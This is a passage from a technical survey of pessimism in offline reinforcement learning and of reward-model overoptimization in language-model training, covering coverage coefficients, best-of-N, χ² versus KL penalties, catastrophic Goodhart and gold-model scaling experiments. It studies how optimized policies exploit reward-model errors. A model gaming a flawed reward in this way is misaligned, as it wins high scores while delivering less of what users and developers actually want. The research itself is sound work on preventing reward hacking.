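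These results compare rules on problems where the data cover the best policy to a stated degree. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) instead fixes the number of trials of each option and considers every possible set of true values. Pessimism, choosing the highest estimate and even choosing the highest upper bound then all have optimal worst-case regret up to a logarithmic factor, because in the worst case the best option has few trials and no rule can reliably identify it. The argument for pessimism therefore depends on wanting to do well when the data cover a good policy.

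Whether to optimize a lower bound also depends on the goal. Suppose option A is certainly worth 0.5, and option B is worth somewhere between 0.4 and 1. Under pessimism, A is the better choice because its guaranteed value is higher. But A could have a regret of 0.5, while B's regret is at most 0.1, so someone who wants to limit the worst possible regret should pick B. Jiang and Xie stress that maximizing value and minimizing regret are normally the same goal but become different goals once the analyst plans for the worst case.

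### Penalties for uncertainty and for distance from the data

Buckman and colleagues study partial pessimism, with a parameter α between 0 and 1. Let U(π) be a limit on the error of each policy's estimate that holds for all policies at once with high probability. Their Theorem 2 covers the choice of the highest estimate (α = 0), and Theorem 3 covers subtracting α times the uncertainty:

regret ≤ min over π of { J(π*) − J(π) + (1 + α) U(π) } + (1 − α) × max over π of U(π).

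In the example with 1,001 options, U is 0.023 for the well-tested option and 1, the largest possible error, for each of the others. The bound is 1.02 for α = 0, 0.53 for α = 0.5 and 0.05 for α = 1. Raising α never makes the bound worse, because no policy's uncertainty exceeds the maximum. Buckman and colleagues still expect the best α to lie between 0 and 1. They must be referring to actual regret, which may be well below the bound when U overstates the typical error.

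Another approach penalizes a policy for differing from the action frequencies in the log, whatever the data show about the rewards. Buckman and colleagues call this proximal pessimism. At each state, the penalty is α × TV / (1 − γ)², where TV is the total variation distance, or half the sum of the absolute differences between the policy's action probabilities and the logged frequencies. Theorem 4 shows that this penalty also shrinks the term for the largest overestimate and removes it at α = 1.

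However, the resulting lower bound is loose. With rewards between 0 and 1, moving a probability of q from one action to another can gain at most q/(1 − γ), while the penalty can reach αq/(1 − γ)². If α is at least 1 − γ, no change gains more than its penalty, and the method imitates the log. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, this happens for any α of 0.01 or more.

With more data, the uncertainty penalty shrinks and the method approaches the best policy, but the distance penalty stays the same, so a method that uses it may never reach that policy. Buckman and colleagues show that a distance penalty amounts to an uncertainty penalty that assumes the largest possible uncertainty about every action.

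Some methods measure the distance by KL divergence. Jiang and Xie warn that this is a weak restriction, because the logarithm allows very large probability ratios. The policy that always gives the one-in-10,000 wrong answer, for example, has a KL divergence of only 9.2 nats, although its coverage coefficient is 10,000.

Buckman and colleagues tested these predictions on an 8 × 8 grid with four possible moves. Each move had a 20% chance of going in a random direction, and the rewards were 0 or 1. They compared imitation, choosing the policy with the highest estimate, and both kinds of pessimism, averaging the results over 1,000 runs. One experiment used 2,000 recorded moves and varied the policy that produced them from random to optimal. The other varied the number of recorded moves from one to 200,000, using a policy that acted at random half the time.

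The results matched the theory. Choosing the highest estimate worked well on data from random behavior and badly on data from a nearly deterministic policy. Penalizing uncertainty gave the best results overall. Penalizing distance did somewhat better than imitation but did not reach the optimum as data accumulated.

They then trained neural networks on four MinAtar games, simplified versions of Atari games. Each dataset had 500,000 moves from a policy somewhere between near-optimal and random. They tested only the distance penalty, because they knew of no sound way to calculate a neural network's uncertainty. Policies trained with the penalty matched a near-optimal policy when the data came from one, and did somewhat better than imitation when the data were more varied. In Freeway, though, they barely improved on imitation, while choosing the policy with the highest estimate was near-optimal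 on data with an intermediate amount of randomness. The evidence from these games is weaker than the evidence from the grid because each setting had only three runs.

### Lower bounds for neural networks

The proof requires valid lower bounds, which are hard to get for neural networks. A standard method, pessimistic value iteration, works backward from the last step and subtracts a penalty from the predicted value of each state and action. Jiang and Xie show that if every penalty is at least as large as the prediction error at that state and action, the method's regret is at most twice the total penalty along the comparator's path. When values are linear in known features, a formula gives such penalties. A common approach for neural networks applies this formula to the features in the network's last layer, but the guarantee then fails because the network learned those features from the same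 data.

The version-space method doesn't need a penalty for each state and action, but it requires finding the lowest value among all the functions that fit the data, which is a difficult optimization problem for neural networks. According to Jiang and Xie, practical implementations replace this search with standard step-by-step updates and lose the guarantee.

Recent work has not removed the difficulty. *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step's uncertainty is hard to quantify because the estimate depends on the lower bounds from previous steps. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts β times the standard deviation of two networks' predictions from their mean and calls the result a lower confidence bound. But if both networks give an action a value of 1 and its true value is 0, their standard deviation is zero and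 the supposed lower bound is 1 for any β. Larger ensembles can have the same problem when their members share an error.

*Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) treats its penalty as an adjustment to the algorithm and notes that interpreting the penalty as a valid lower confidence bound would require a separate proof of calibration. Its performance bounds don't assume the penalty gives a valid lower bound, so they include the error of the value estimates as a separate term.

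In practice, a penalty on a neural network's estimate usually makes overestimates less likely but doesn't rule them out, and how much it helps has to be measured.

### The cost of too much caution

As the allowance grows, a pessimistic rule's choices depend less on rewards and more on how often each action appears in the log. The extreme case is imitation, which can't improve on the reference policy. *Mildly Conservative Regularized Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also finds that too much caution hinders improvement and proposes a weaker constraint that lets the policy move slightly away from the data.

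Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, question whether a penalty is needed at all. In their simplest example, the log contains only one of two actions, and that action succeeds half the time. With a large enough penalty, the policy always chooses that action, even if the other one is much better. They instead use many models that fit the data to train a policy with memory. When deployed, this policy briefly tries the unknown action and then settles on whichever action works better. It does slightly worse than the penalized policy when the unknown action is bad and much better when it is good. This approach requires repeated attempts (100 in the example) and an environment where a failed trial does little harm.

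They also varied the weight of an uncertainty penalty in experiments with simulated walking and running robots. The table gives average scores from two collections of datasets.

| Weight of the penalty | 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL, 12 datasets | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL, 9 datasets | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |

Results varied much more between datasets than the averages suggest. Across 33 datasets, including other tasks, the method without a penalty was among the best on 10 of the 18 with low-quality data or moderate coverage, but on only 3 of the 15 with medium-quality data and narrow coverage. On one narrow dataset, for a hopping robot, adding a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The best cautious methods also averaged 83.6 on D4RL and 73.3 on NeoRL, higher than the unpenalized method on both.

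The unpenalized method still uses uncertainty, since it trains on sequences simulated by the learned models and cuts each one off when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the data. When Ni and colleagues cut the sequences off much earlier, the average D4RL score fell to 22.5. With shorter sequences, training depends more on the learned value of the final state, which was often far too high.

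Choosing how much caution to use is a separate problem. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset by measuring performance in the real environment, which they describe as common practice. An analyst who has only a log can't do this. Buckman and colleagues make the same objection to tuning α, since testing each candidate policy provides the information that the log was supposed to replace.

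The pattern of the penalties can matter more than their size. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, studied a simulated robot arm trained in four orientations and tested in new ones. They trained networks on values deliberately understated by a penalty. When the penalty was the same in all four training orientations, performance in new orientations stayed close to optimal, even with a penalty about 10 times the largest possible total reward. When the penalty differed between orientations, performance was never better than with a uniform penalty, and it fell as the penalties grew.

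Weltevrede and colleagues also prove that heavy but symmetric pessimism can generalize better than mild but uneven pessimism. Their theorems assume very wide networks and, more importantly, that a best action still has the highest value in the training situations after the values are understated. A strong penalty on rarely tried actions can change which action has the highest value, so the result does not remove the risk of falling back on imitation.

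Another way to limit the harm from caution is to be pessimistic about a policy's improvement over a reference policy instead of its value. Jiang and Xie describe a rule that picks the policy with the highest worst-case value of J(π) − J(π_ref) across all models of the system that fit the data. The reference policy's improvement over itself is zero under every model, so if it is in the policy class, the chosen policy's worst-case improvement is at least zero. The chosen policy is therefore no worse than the reference policy, as long as the true model is among those that fit the data.

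## Theorems on reward models that are accurate on average

A pessimistic rule needs a limit on the error of each policy's estimate. For reward models, theorists usually derive that limit from the mean squared error ε² on responses from the reference policy. Huang and colleagues (2025) call this average arguably the most common way to describe a reward model's errors. As with logged data, using it to limit the error for other policies requires a coverage coefficient.

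### From average error to error in value

Fix a prompt x. Let Δ(y) be the score of response y minus its true reward, and let w(y) = π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x). The error in the value of π is the average of Δ over the responses of π, which equals a weighted average over the responses of the reference policy:

Ĵ(π) − J(π) = E_ref[ w(y) Δ(y) ].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average is at most the product of the root mean squares of w and Δ, so

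|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ √( E_ref[w²] × E_ref[Δ²] ) = √( C ε² ).

The coverage coefficient C = E_ref[w²] is also the average of w over the responses of π. It is 1 for the reference policy and 1/p for a policy that always gives the same response, where p is that response's probability under the reference policy. The coefficient used above for logged data was the largest ratio, which is at least as large as C.

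Once the reward model is fixed, nothing in this inequality is random, so it holds for every policy at once, including one chosen by searching for a high score. The error bound, however, depends on the policy. With ε = 0.01, the error is at most 0.01 for the reference policy and 0.1 for a policy with C = 100.

In the earlier example, the reward model's only error is to give the top score of 1 to bad responses that are worth 0. These make up one in 10,000 reference responses, so ε = 0.01. We also assume the true rewards of the other responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely as it is under the reference policy, so C ≤ N and the overestimate is at most √(Nε²).

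| N | Chance of returning a bad response | Average score | Average true reward | Limit on the overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.909 | 0.908 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.999 | 0.904 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.000 | 0.368 | 1.00 |

The score rises throughout, while the true reward peaks near N = 100 and then falls. Systematic error alone causes this reward overoptimization. At N = 10,000 the limit is vacuous, because no overestimate can exceed 1.

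Testing the reward model on reference responses would probably not reveal the problem. A test on 1,000 fresh responses would contain no bad response about 90% of the time, and the measured error would then be zero.

At N = 100 the limit is ten times the actual overestimate, but the overestimate is much closer to the limit for another reward model with the same mean squared error. Suppose this model errs only on responses with a total probability of 1 in 100, overrating each by 0.1 and ranking them above all others. Best-of-100 returns one of these responses 63% of the time, so the overestimate is 0.063.

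### A limit for every selection method

Huang and colleagues prove that no selection method can avoid this dependence on coverage. Take any reference policy and any method that sees only sampled responses, their probabilities and their scores. For any C* of at least 16, up to the largest coefficient that any policy has, there are a true reward, a reward model with mean squared error ε² and a comparator policy with C ≤ C* for which

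regret ≥ ¼ √( C* ε² ).

With ε = 0.01, this is 0.025 for C* = 100 and 0.25 for C* = 10,000.

A simple case shows where the limit comes from. Suppose the reward model gives every response the same score, and the reference policy produces responses of type A and type B with probability 1/C each. The true reward of one type, either A or B, is √C × ε higher than its score, and all other scores are correct. The mean squared error is ε² in both cases. The scores are also the same in both cases, so the selection method must behave the same way. It cannot return each type more than half the time, so in one of the two cases it loses at least ½√(Cε²) compared with a policy that always returns the better type. Drawing more responses doesn't help, because the scores contain no information about which type is better.

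### How best-of-N compares with this limit

Let R be the largest possible reward and C the comparator's coefficient. If N is at least a constant times C ln(R/ε), Huang and colleagues show that the regret of best-of-N is at most of order

R C ln(R/ε) / N + √( N ε² ).

The term with N in the denominator reflects the risk that none of the N responses is as good as the comparator's. It shrinks as N grows, while the term for the reward model's errors increases. The two terms balance at a critical value of N, of order

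( R C ln(R/ε) / ε )^(2/3),

where the regret is at most of order ( R C ε² ln(R/ε) )^(1/3). Beyond this N, the guarantee gets worse.

With R = 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.01, and leaving out constants, the critical N is about 280 and the regret bound is about 0.17. The general limit √(Cε²) is of order 0.03. The best-of-N bound also shrinks more slowly as the reward model improves. The model's mean squared error must fall by a factor of about eight to halve that bound, compared with four to halve the general limit.

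A better proof could not remove best-of-N's slower rate. Huang and colleagues construct problems with a well-covered comparator on which the regret is at least of order ε^(2/3) for every N, up to logarithmic factors. This happens because N must be large to find good responses, but keeping N small is the only protection against the reward model's errors.

Best-of-N does better when C_∞, the largest ratio of the comparator's probabilities to the reference policy's, is small. With N of order C_∞ ln(R/ε), the regret is at most of order √( C_∞ ε² ln(R/ε) ), which is close to the general limit when C_∞ is close to C. The two are equal when every response is either right or wrong and the comparator draws only right responses, in the same proportions as the reference policy. For example, if 10% of reference responses are right, C and C_∞ are both 10. In theory, best-of-N can therefore be nearly optimal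 on such tasks with a well-chosen N.

### Sampling according to a lower bound

The inequality for average error leads to a lower bound on every policy's value. For any β > 0,

√( C ε² ) ≤ βC/2 + ε²/(2β),

because the difference between the two sides is half the square of √(βC) − ε/√β. It follows that

L(π) = Ĵ(π) − βC/2 − ε²/(2β)

never exceeds J(π). The last term is the same for every policy, so choosing the policy with the highest lower bound only requires maximizing Ĵ(π) − βC/2. By the standard argument for pessimism, the regret relative to any comparator is at most

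√( C ε² ) + βC/2 + ε²/(2β),

where C is now the comparator's coefficient. With β = ε/√C, this equals 2√(Cε²), which matches the limit for all selection methods up to a constant.

Statisticians know the penalty as the χ²-divergence, D_χ² = (C − 1)/2. Huang and colleagues give the policy that maximizes Ĵ(π) − βD_χ²:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × max{ 0, ( r̂(x, y) − λ ) / β },

where r̂ is the reward model's score and λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This policy never returns responses that score below λ. Above λ, the weight grows in proportion to the score, so even the highest score gets a limited weight. Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, draws from this policy approximately, without retraining the language model:

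1. It draws N responses from the reference policy and finds the λ for which the average weight is 1.
2. It draws new responses one at a time and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight.
3. It returns the first response it accepts. If it accepts none of N responses, it returns one further draw.

In the example with bad responses, setting β = 0.001 makes the largest weight about 45. The target policy then returns a bad response 0.45% of the time and has an average true reward of 0.98, about the same as best-of-100. Allowing 10,000 draws doesn't change this policy, while best-of-10,000 returns a bad response 63% of the time.

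The theorem therefore holds for every N above a threshold of order R/β, up to logarithms. Performance that starts above the guarantee can still decline as N grows, but it cannot fall below the guarantee. The best β depends on ε² and on the comparator's coverage, which are usually unknown, so someone still has to choose how cautious to be. Huang and colleagues found in their experiments that this choice matters in practice.

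### Why a KL penalty may not be enough

Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually penalize KL divergence from the reference policy. To see how weak this penalty can be, suppose training raises the share of bad responses from 1 in 10,000 to 10% and reduces all the others in proportion. The KL divergence is

0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.0001) + 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.9999) = 0.60 nats,

while the coverage coefficient is

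0.1² / 0.0001 + 0.9² / 0.9999 = 101.

The usual formula gives a KL divergence of 0.64 nats for best-of-4, so a KL budget that permits best-of-4 also permits this policy. Yet best-of-4 returns a bad response only 0.04% of the time. The limit √(Cε²) for this policy is 0.1, which is almost exactly the actual overestimate.

The difference is larger for rarer responses. If the bad responses start at one in a million, raising them to 10% gives a KL divergence of 1.06 nats, only 0.46 more than before, but C rises to about 10,000. A small χ²-divergence guarantees a small KL divergence, but the converse is false, so subtracting a multiple of the KL divergence does not generally give a valid lower bound for a reward model that is accurate only on average.

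*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the consequences with an example that has four possible responses and 1,000 comparisons.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Score from the wrong reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare A | 0.05% | 1 | 0 |
| Rare B | 0.05% | 0 | 1 |
| Filler | 49.9% | 0 | 0 |

The analyst considers only two reward models, the correct one and the wrong one in the table. There is a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in any comparison. Both models then fit the data equally well, so the fitting procedure may return the wrong one. No method can reliably find rare A, but a method should be able to do about as well as the policy that always gives the safe response, for which C is only 2.

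The next table shows what happens when a policy maximizes the wrong reward model's score minus β times a penalty. Regret is relative to the safe response.

| β | Chance of rare B, KL | Regret, KL | Chance of rare B, χ² | Regret, χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.48 | 0.6% | 0.003 |
| 0.145 | 3% | 0.03 | 0.3% | 0.001 |
| 0.25 | 0.6% | 0.06 | 0.2% | 0.001 |

With a weak KL penalty, the policy nearly always gives the worthless rare response, and with a strong one it gives the filler too often. The best β, near 0.145, still loses about 20 times as much as the χ² penalty. A well-chosen KL penalty limits the loss in this small example, but Huang and colleagues (2024) also give a more elaborate example in which no β works well.

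This is because the solution under a KL penalty multiplies a response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, up to e^(R/β), while the χ² penalty limits the factor to about 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

### A χ² penalty for preference training

The lower bound above assumes the reward model is given. Huang and colleagues (2024) also account for the data needed to learn one. They modify Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. DPO treats β ln w(y) as the score of response y, up to a constant for each prompt, and adjusts the language model until these scores predict the preferred responses. Their method, χPO, replaces this score with β(w(y) + ln w(y)). The resulting policy maximizes its own implied reward minus a χ² penalty and a KL penalty.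 The KL penalty is included for a technical reason, and the guarantee needs only a small amount of it.

With n comparisons and a well-chosen β, the regret relative to a comparator with coefficient C is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of order

V e^(2R) √( C ln(|Π|/δ) / n ),

where V limits the range of the implied rewards. The corresponding guarantee for DPO depends on the largest coefficient in the class.

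The factor e^(2R) comes from the Bradley–Terry model and can be very large. A response whose reward is higher by 5 wins 99.3% of its comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 6 wins 99.8%, so labels contain little information about the size of large gaps. The best β again depends on the unknown C. Choosing β without using C gives a guarantee for all comparators at once, but the bound then has C in place of √C.

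The theorem also assumes that the reference policy generated the responses, that the policy class contains the best policy under the combined penalty, and that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. If preferences don't come from a single score for each response, covering one comparator is no longer enough for any method. For that case, Huang and colleagues (2024) prove a guarantee for an iterative version of χPO under a stronger coverage condition.

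### When a KL penalty does work

A KL penalty limits the average error if extreme errors are rare enough. When the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a policy with a KL divergence of D can raise the average error by at most σ√(2D). The same inequality gave the bound based on mutual information. In the example with bad responses, the root mean squared error is 0.01, but one response in 10,000 has an error 100 times as large. If the errors were normally distributed with σ = 0.01, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.6 nats could raise the average error by at most 0.011, but the actual increase is 0.1.

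*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies unbounded rewards, where the difference becomes extreme. It writes the score U as the true reward V plus an error X. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. The paper proves that, for any heavy-tailed distribution of scores, there are policies with arbitrarily high average scores and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

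The construction raises the chance of a score above t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average. The table gives the KL divergence for c = 10 and two tails.

| t | New chance of exceeding t | KL if the original chance is 1/t² | KL if the original chance is e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.001 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can keep its gain in average score while the divergence falls towards zero. If the true reward is light-tailed, the average true reward is then no higher than under the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

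They also prove two results in favor of KL penalties. If the scores are light-tailed, a limit on the KL divergence limits the average score, and the possible gain vanishes as the divergence goes to zero. If the true reward and the error are both light-tailed, independent of each other and the true reward has no upper limit, then gradually weakening the penalty makes the average true reward grow without limit. (This result also assumes that scores have a continuous distribution.)

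Independence is the hardest condition to meet. It fails in the example with bad responses, where the reward model errs precisely on the worthless ones, and Kwa and colleagues say that it seems not to hold in practice. Bounded rewards rule out the infinite version of the problem, but in the example a bounded score can still be badly wrong at 0.6 nats.

The result also depends on the error's tail when a score threshold replaces the KL penalty. Suppose a policy picks at random among responses that score above t. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, a very high score almost always reflects a large error, so the average true reward returns to its original level as t rises. If the error's tail is sufficiently light and the true reward is unbounded, the average true reward grows without limit.

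Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, the larger with seven billion parameters. Scores for text from a language model were approximately normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. They therefore found no clear sign of heavy tails, but they tested small models and measured the scores, not the errors in them.

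Even with heavy tails, the theorem shows only that misleading policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think an ordinary KL penalty would more likely let both the score and the divergence grow. They are more worried about training that fixes the divergence at a target, because the policy can then raise its score by making rare errors more extreme.

### Pessimism when fitting the reward

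Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) showed in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that a fitted reward model can converge while the policy that maximizes it remains bad. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features and estimate the weights θ by maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model. With n comparisons, the error in the estimated weights is at most of order √(d/n) in the directions that the comparisons cover, but it can be arbitrarily large in other directions.

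Maximum likelihood can make this problem worse. If a response appears in only one comparison and wins, a higher score for that response always raises the probability that the model assigns to the win. Maximum likelihood alone then sets no upper limit on the score, so the fitted score depends on the limit that the analyst has placed on the weights.

Their pessimistic method, like the version-space method, gives each policy the lowest value compatible with the data. If φ(π) is the policy's average feature vector, the lower bound is

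L(π) = (φ(π) − v)ᵀ θ̂ − f × √( (φ(π) − v)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (φ(π) − v) ).

Here f is the radius of the set of compatible weights, and Σ is the average outer product of the feature differences in the comparisons. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse finite. The square root is large when the policy depends on feature directions that the comparisons barely cover.

The vector v is a baseline, such as the most common feature vector in the data. Comparisons measure only differences between responses, so without a baseline the penalty can be huge even for a policy whose differences from common responses are well measured. Subtracting the baseline changes every policy's estimate by the same amount.

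Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which maximizing the fitted reward gives an expected regret of at least 0.1 for every n above 1. On the same problem, the pessimistic policy's regret is at most a constant times ln(1/δ)/√n, with probability at least 1 − δ. They also prove that, when the data cover the best policy to a stated degree, no method can improve on the pessimistic rate by more than a constant factor.

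These results require the features to be fixed in advance. For neural networks, Zhu and colleagues suggest approximations, including penalties that keep the policy close to the original, and they regard their analysis as justifying such penalties. The later results on KL divergence qualify this justification by showing that the type of penalty matters.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) applies the same idea to best-of-N. It estimates how reliable different labelers are, calculates a confidence interval for each response's reward, and selects the response with the highest lower limit. With linear rewards, the expected regret falls in proportion to 1/√n. But each interval is for a single response, so a guarantee for all N candidates at once would need wider intervals.

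### Comparisons from an unknown source

The guarantee for χPO requires the probabilities of the policy that generated the comparisons, and developers often don't have them. For instance, the UltraFeedback dataset contains responses from a pool of models including GPT-4, whose probabilities are not public.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) replaces the explicit coverage penalty with disagreement between several policies. Its method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into separate subsets and trains a policy on each, using a version of DPO adjusted to shrink the estimated gaps between responses. It then puts the policies on a common scale and weights each response by the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it.

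Suppose one policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and another gives them 50%, 5% and 45%. Ignoring the adjustment for scale, the lower probabilities for A, B and C are 50%, 5% and 10%. Dividing these by their sum gives A about 77%, B 8% and C 15%. PEPO can draw from this distribution by sampling a response from one of the policies, then accepting it with a probability equal to the lower of its two probabilities divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. In this example it accepts 65% of draws, and it would accept fewer if the policies disagreed more.

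Barla and colleagues prove a guarantee that depends on the coverage of a single comparator, without assuming anything about the source of the responses. The proof covers a finite table of prompts and responses in which each entry is learned separately, which is far from how a language model generalizes. Splitting the data also does not remove biases that all labelers share. In their tests on language models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, PEPO improved on DPO.

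### Training that loses good responses along the way

The guarantees so far concern the policy that a search returns. Training reaches that policy in many small steps, and coverage can get worse along the way. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with a different measure of coverage, the average over prompts of 1/p, where p is the probability that the current policy gives a best response to the prompt. A value of 6 means that finding a best response takes six draws on average.

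REINFORCE is a basic training method that repeatedly adjusts the policy in the direction that increases average reward. In one constructed problem, the original model has a coverage value of at most 6, but to get within g of the best reward, training passes through a policy whose coverage value is exponential in 1/√g. The number of training steps is at least proportional to that value. Reducing g from 0.01 to 0.0001 therefore makes the exponent about ten times as large. These results hold for any strength of KL penalty towards the original model.

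A single training step can raise the average reward while making the best response less likely. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1/6, another has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 1/2, and many responses with a reward of 0 share the remaining probability. REINFORCE changes the log-weight of each response in proportion to its probability times its advantage over the average reward, so the log-weight of the second response rises faster than that of the best one. After one step of size one, the average reward has risen from 0.617 to 0.640, but the probability of the best response has fallen from 16.7% to 16.3%.

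The failure comes from very slow optimization, and training eventually recovers. Neither a reward model's errors nor chance causes it, because the theorem assumes that training uses the true reward and exact gradients. The theorem is relevant to learned evaluators because it shows that a rising score and a KL penalty don't ensure that the policy keeps the good responses it started with.

Huang and colleagues (2026) propose periodically resetting the KL penalty's reference policy to the latest policy. A strong penalty then keeps the policy close to its starting point within each stage of training, but the policy can still move far over many stages. They prove that, for policies that are linear in fixed features before normalization, the number of samples and steps that several of these methods need depends on the original model's coverage.

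With a learned reward model, such resets would create a problem that this theorem doesn't address. If each stage at most doubles any response's probability, ten stages can multiply it by 1,024. The reward model's average error on the original policy's responses would then be a poor guide to its error on the final policy's responses, unless developers also collected new labels along the way.

### A fixed objective and a very capable optimizer

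Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* how much information a fixed reward function must contain to remain safe under almost unlimited optimization. In their model, a designer supplies a proxy reward that depends only on outcomes, without knowing which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about. The agent, which knows how its environment works, then chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

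They define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. One is the value V₀ of the best policy someone could choose without information about the environment or the true reward, such as leaving a robot untrained. The other is the true reward that results from optimizing a reward function containing no such information, and b is the average of this true reward plus half its standard deviation. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold T between b and V₀. In the cases they have in mind, b is close to zero and V₀ is much higher, so a capable agent with an arbitrary goal is dangerous while an incompetent agent is harmless.

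Let p be the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. Avoiding catastrophe then requires the proxy to contain at least

(1/p) × [ T log₂(T/b) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − b)) ]

bits of information about the true reward. With T = 0.5 and b = 0.01, the bracket is 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A comparison label supplies at most one bit, so a designer who relied only on labels would need at least 2.3 million of them.

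A special case explains the factor of 1/p. The outcomes are divided into 1/p groups, and the agent can reach only one group, which the designer cannot identify in advance. The agent picks the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. To be reliably safe, the proxy must rank a safe outcome first in nearly every group, and information about one group is no help with the others.

The bound depends heavily on that last assumption. The theorem requires the true rewards of different outcomes to be independent of each other, so that nothing learned about one outcome applies to another, and independent of what the agent can achieve. Marklund and colleagues extend it to outcomes that form known groups with the same reward, where p is the chance of being able to reach a group. If the agent could reach a typical group in only one environment in a million, the bound would be as large as before,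 but at one environment in ten, the bound in the example would fall to 23 bits.

Marklund and colleagues argue that generalization is unlikely to remove the problem, because similar outcomes tend to be reachable in the same environments. They suggest p could be one in millions or billions for an agent that maintains a company's software. These figures are rough guesses, and the theorem doesn't determine how well a real reward model generalizes.

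They also prove that limited optimization can be useful. For any positive amount of information, some proxy and some strength of KL penalty produce a policy with a higher expected value than V₀. The penalty keeps the agent close to the best uninformed policies, and the result requires only that some of these policies sometimes turn out better than others. The theorem doesn't show how to find the right strength, which depends on the true reward.

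## Experiments with a large reward model standing in for people

Only people can supply the true reward for open-ended answers, and collecting enough of their judgments to follow a policy throughout training is very expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a large reward model in place of people, and most later experiments on reward overoptimization copy their design.

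### The design

1. The reference policy writes two responses to each of many prompts.
2. A large "gold" reward model scores both, and the response with the higher score counts as preferred.
3. The experimenters train smaller reward models, called proxies, on these comparisons.
4. They optimize a policy against one proxy, by best-of-N or reinforcement learning.
5. Along the way, they score the policy's responses with both models. The proxy's average score is Ĵ(π), and the gold model's average score serves as J(π).

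Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used a six-billion-parameter gold model from the company's InstructGPT project. Their proxies had between three million and three billion parameters, and most of their policies had 1.2 billion. They generated 100,000 comparisons and kept 10% for testing. They shifted all scores so that the original policy averaged zero.

The gold model has to be more capable than the proxy. For example, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used a gold model with eight billion parameters for its smaller policies and proxies, and GPT-4.1 nano for those with about three billion parameters.

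### The rise and fall of the gold score

With both optimization methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Let d = √KL, where KL is the optimized policy's divergence from the original one. Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score follows a different function of d for each method.

| Method | Gain in gold score | d at the peak | Gain at the peak | d at which the gain is gone |
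|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | d(α − βd) | α/(2β) | α²/(4β) | α/β |
| Reinforcement learning | d(α − β ln d) | e^(α/β − 1) | β e^(α/β − 1) | e^(α/β) |

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. With a larger β, the gold score peaks at a lower value and a smaller KL divergence. The gain in gold score falls back to zero at 4 times the KL divergence at which it peaks for best-of-N, and at 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

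Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and the curve then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The curve for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite.

Later data do not clearly favor either the reinforcement-learning form or the best-of-N form. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but the best-of-N form, a quadratic in √KL, did about as well as the curve.

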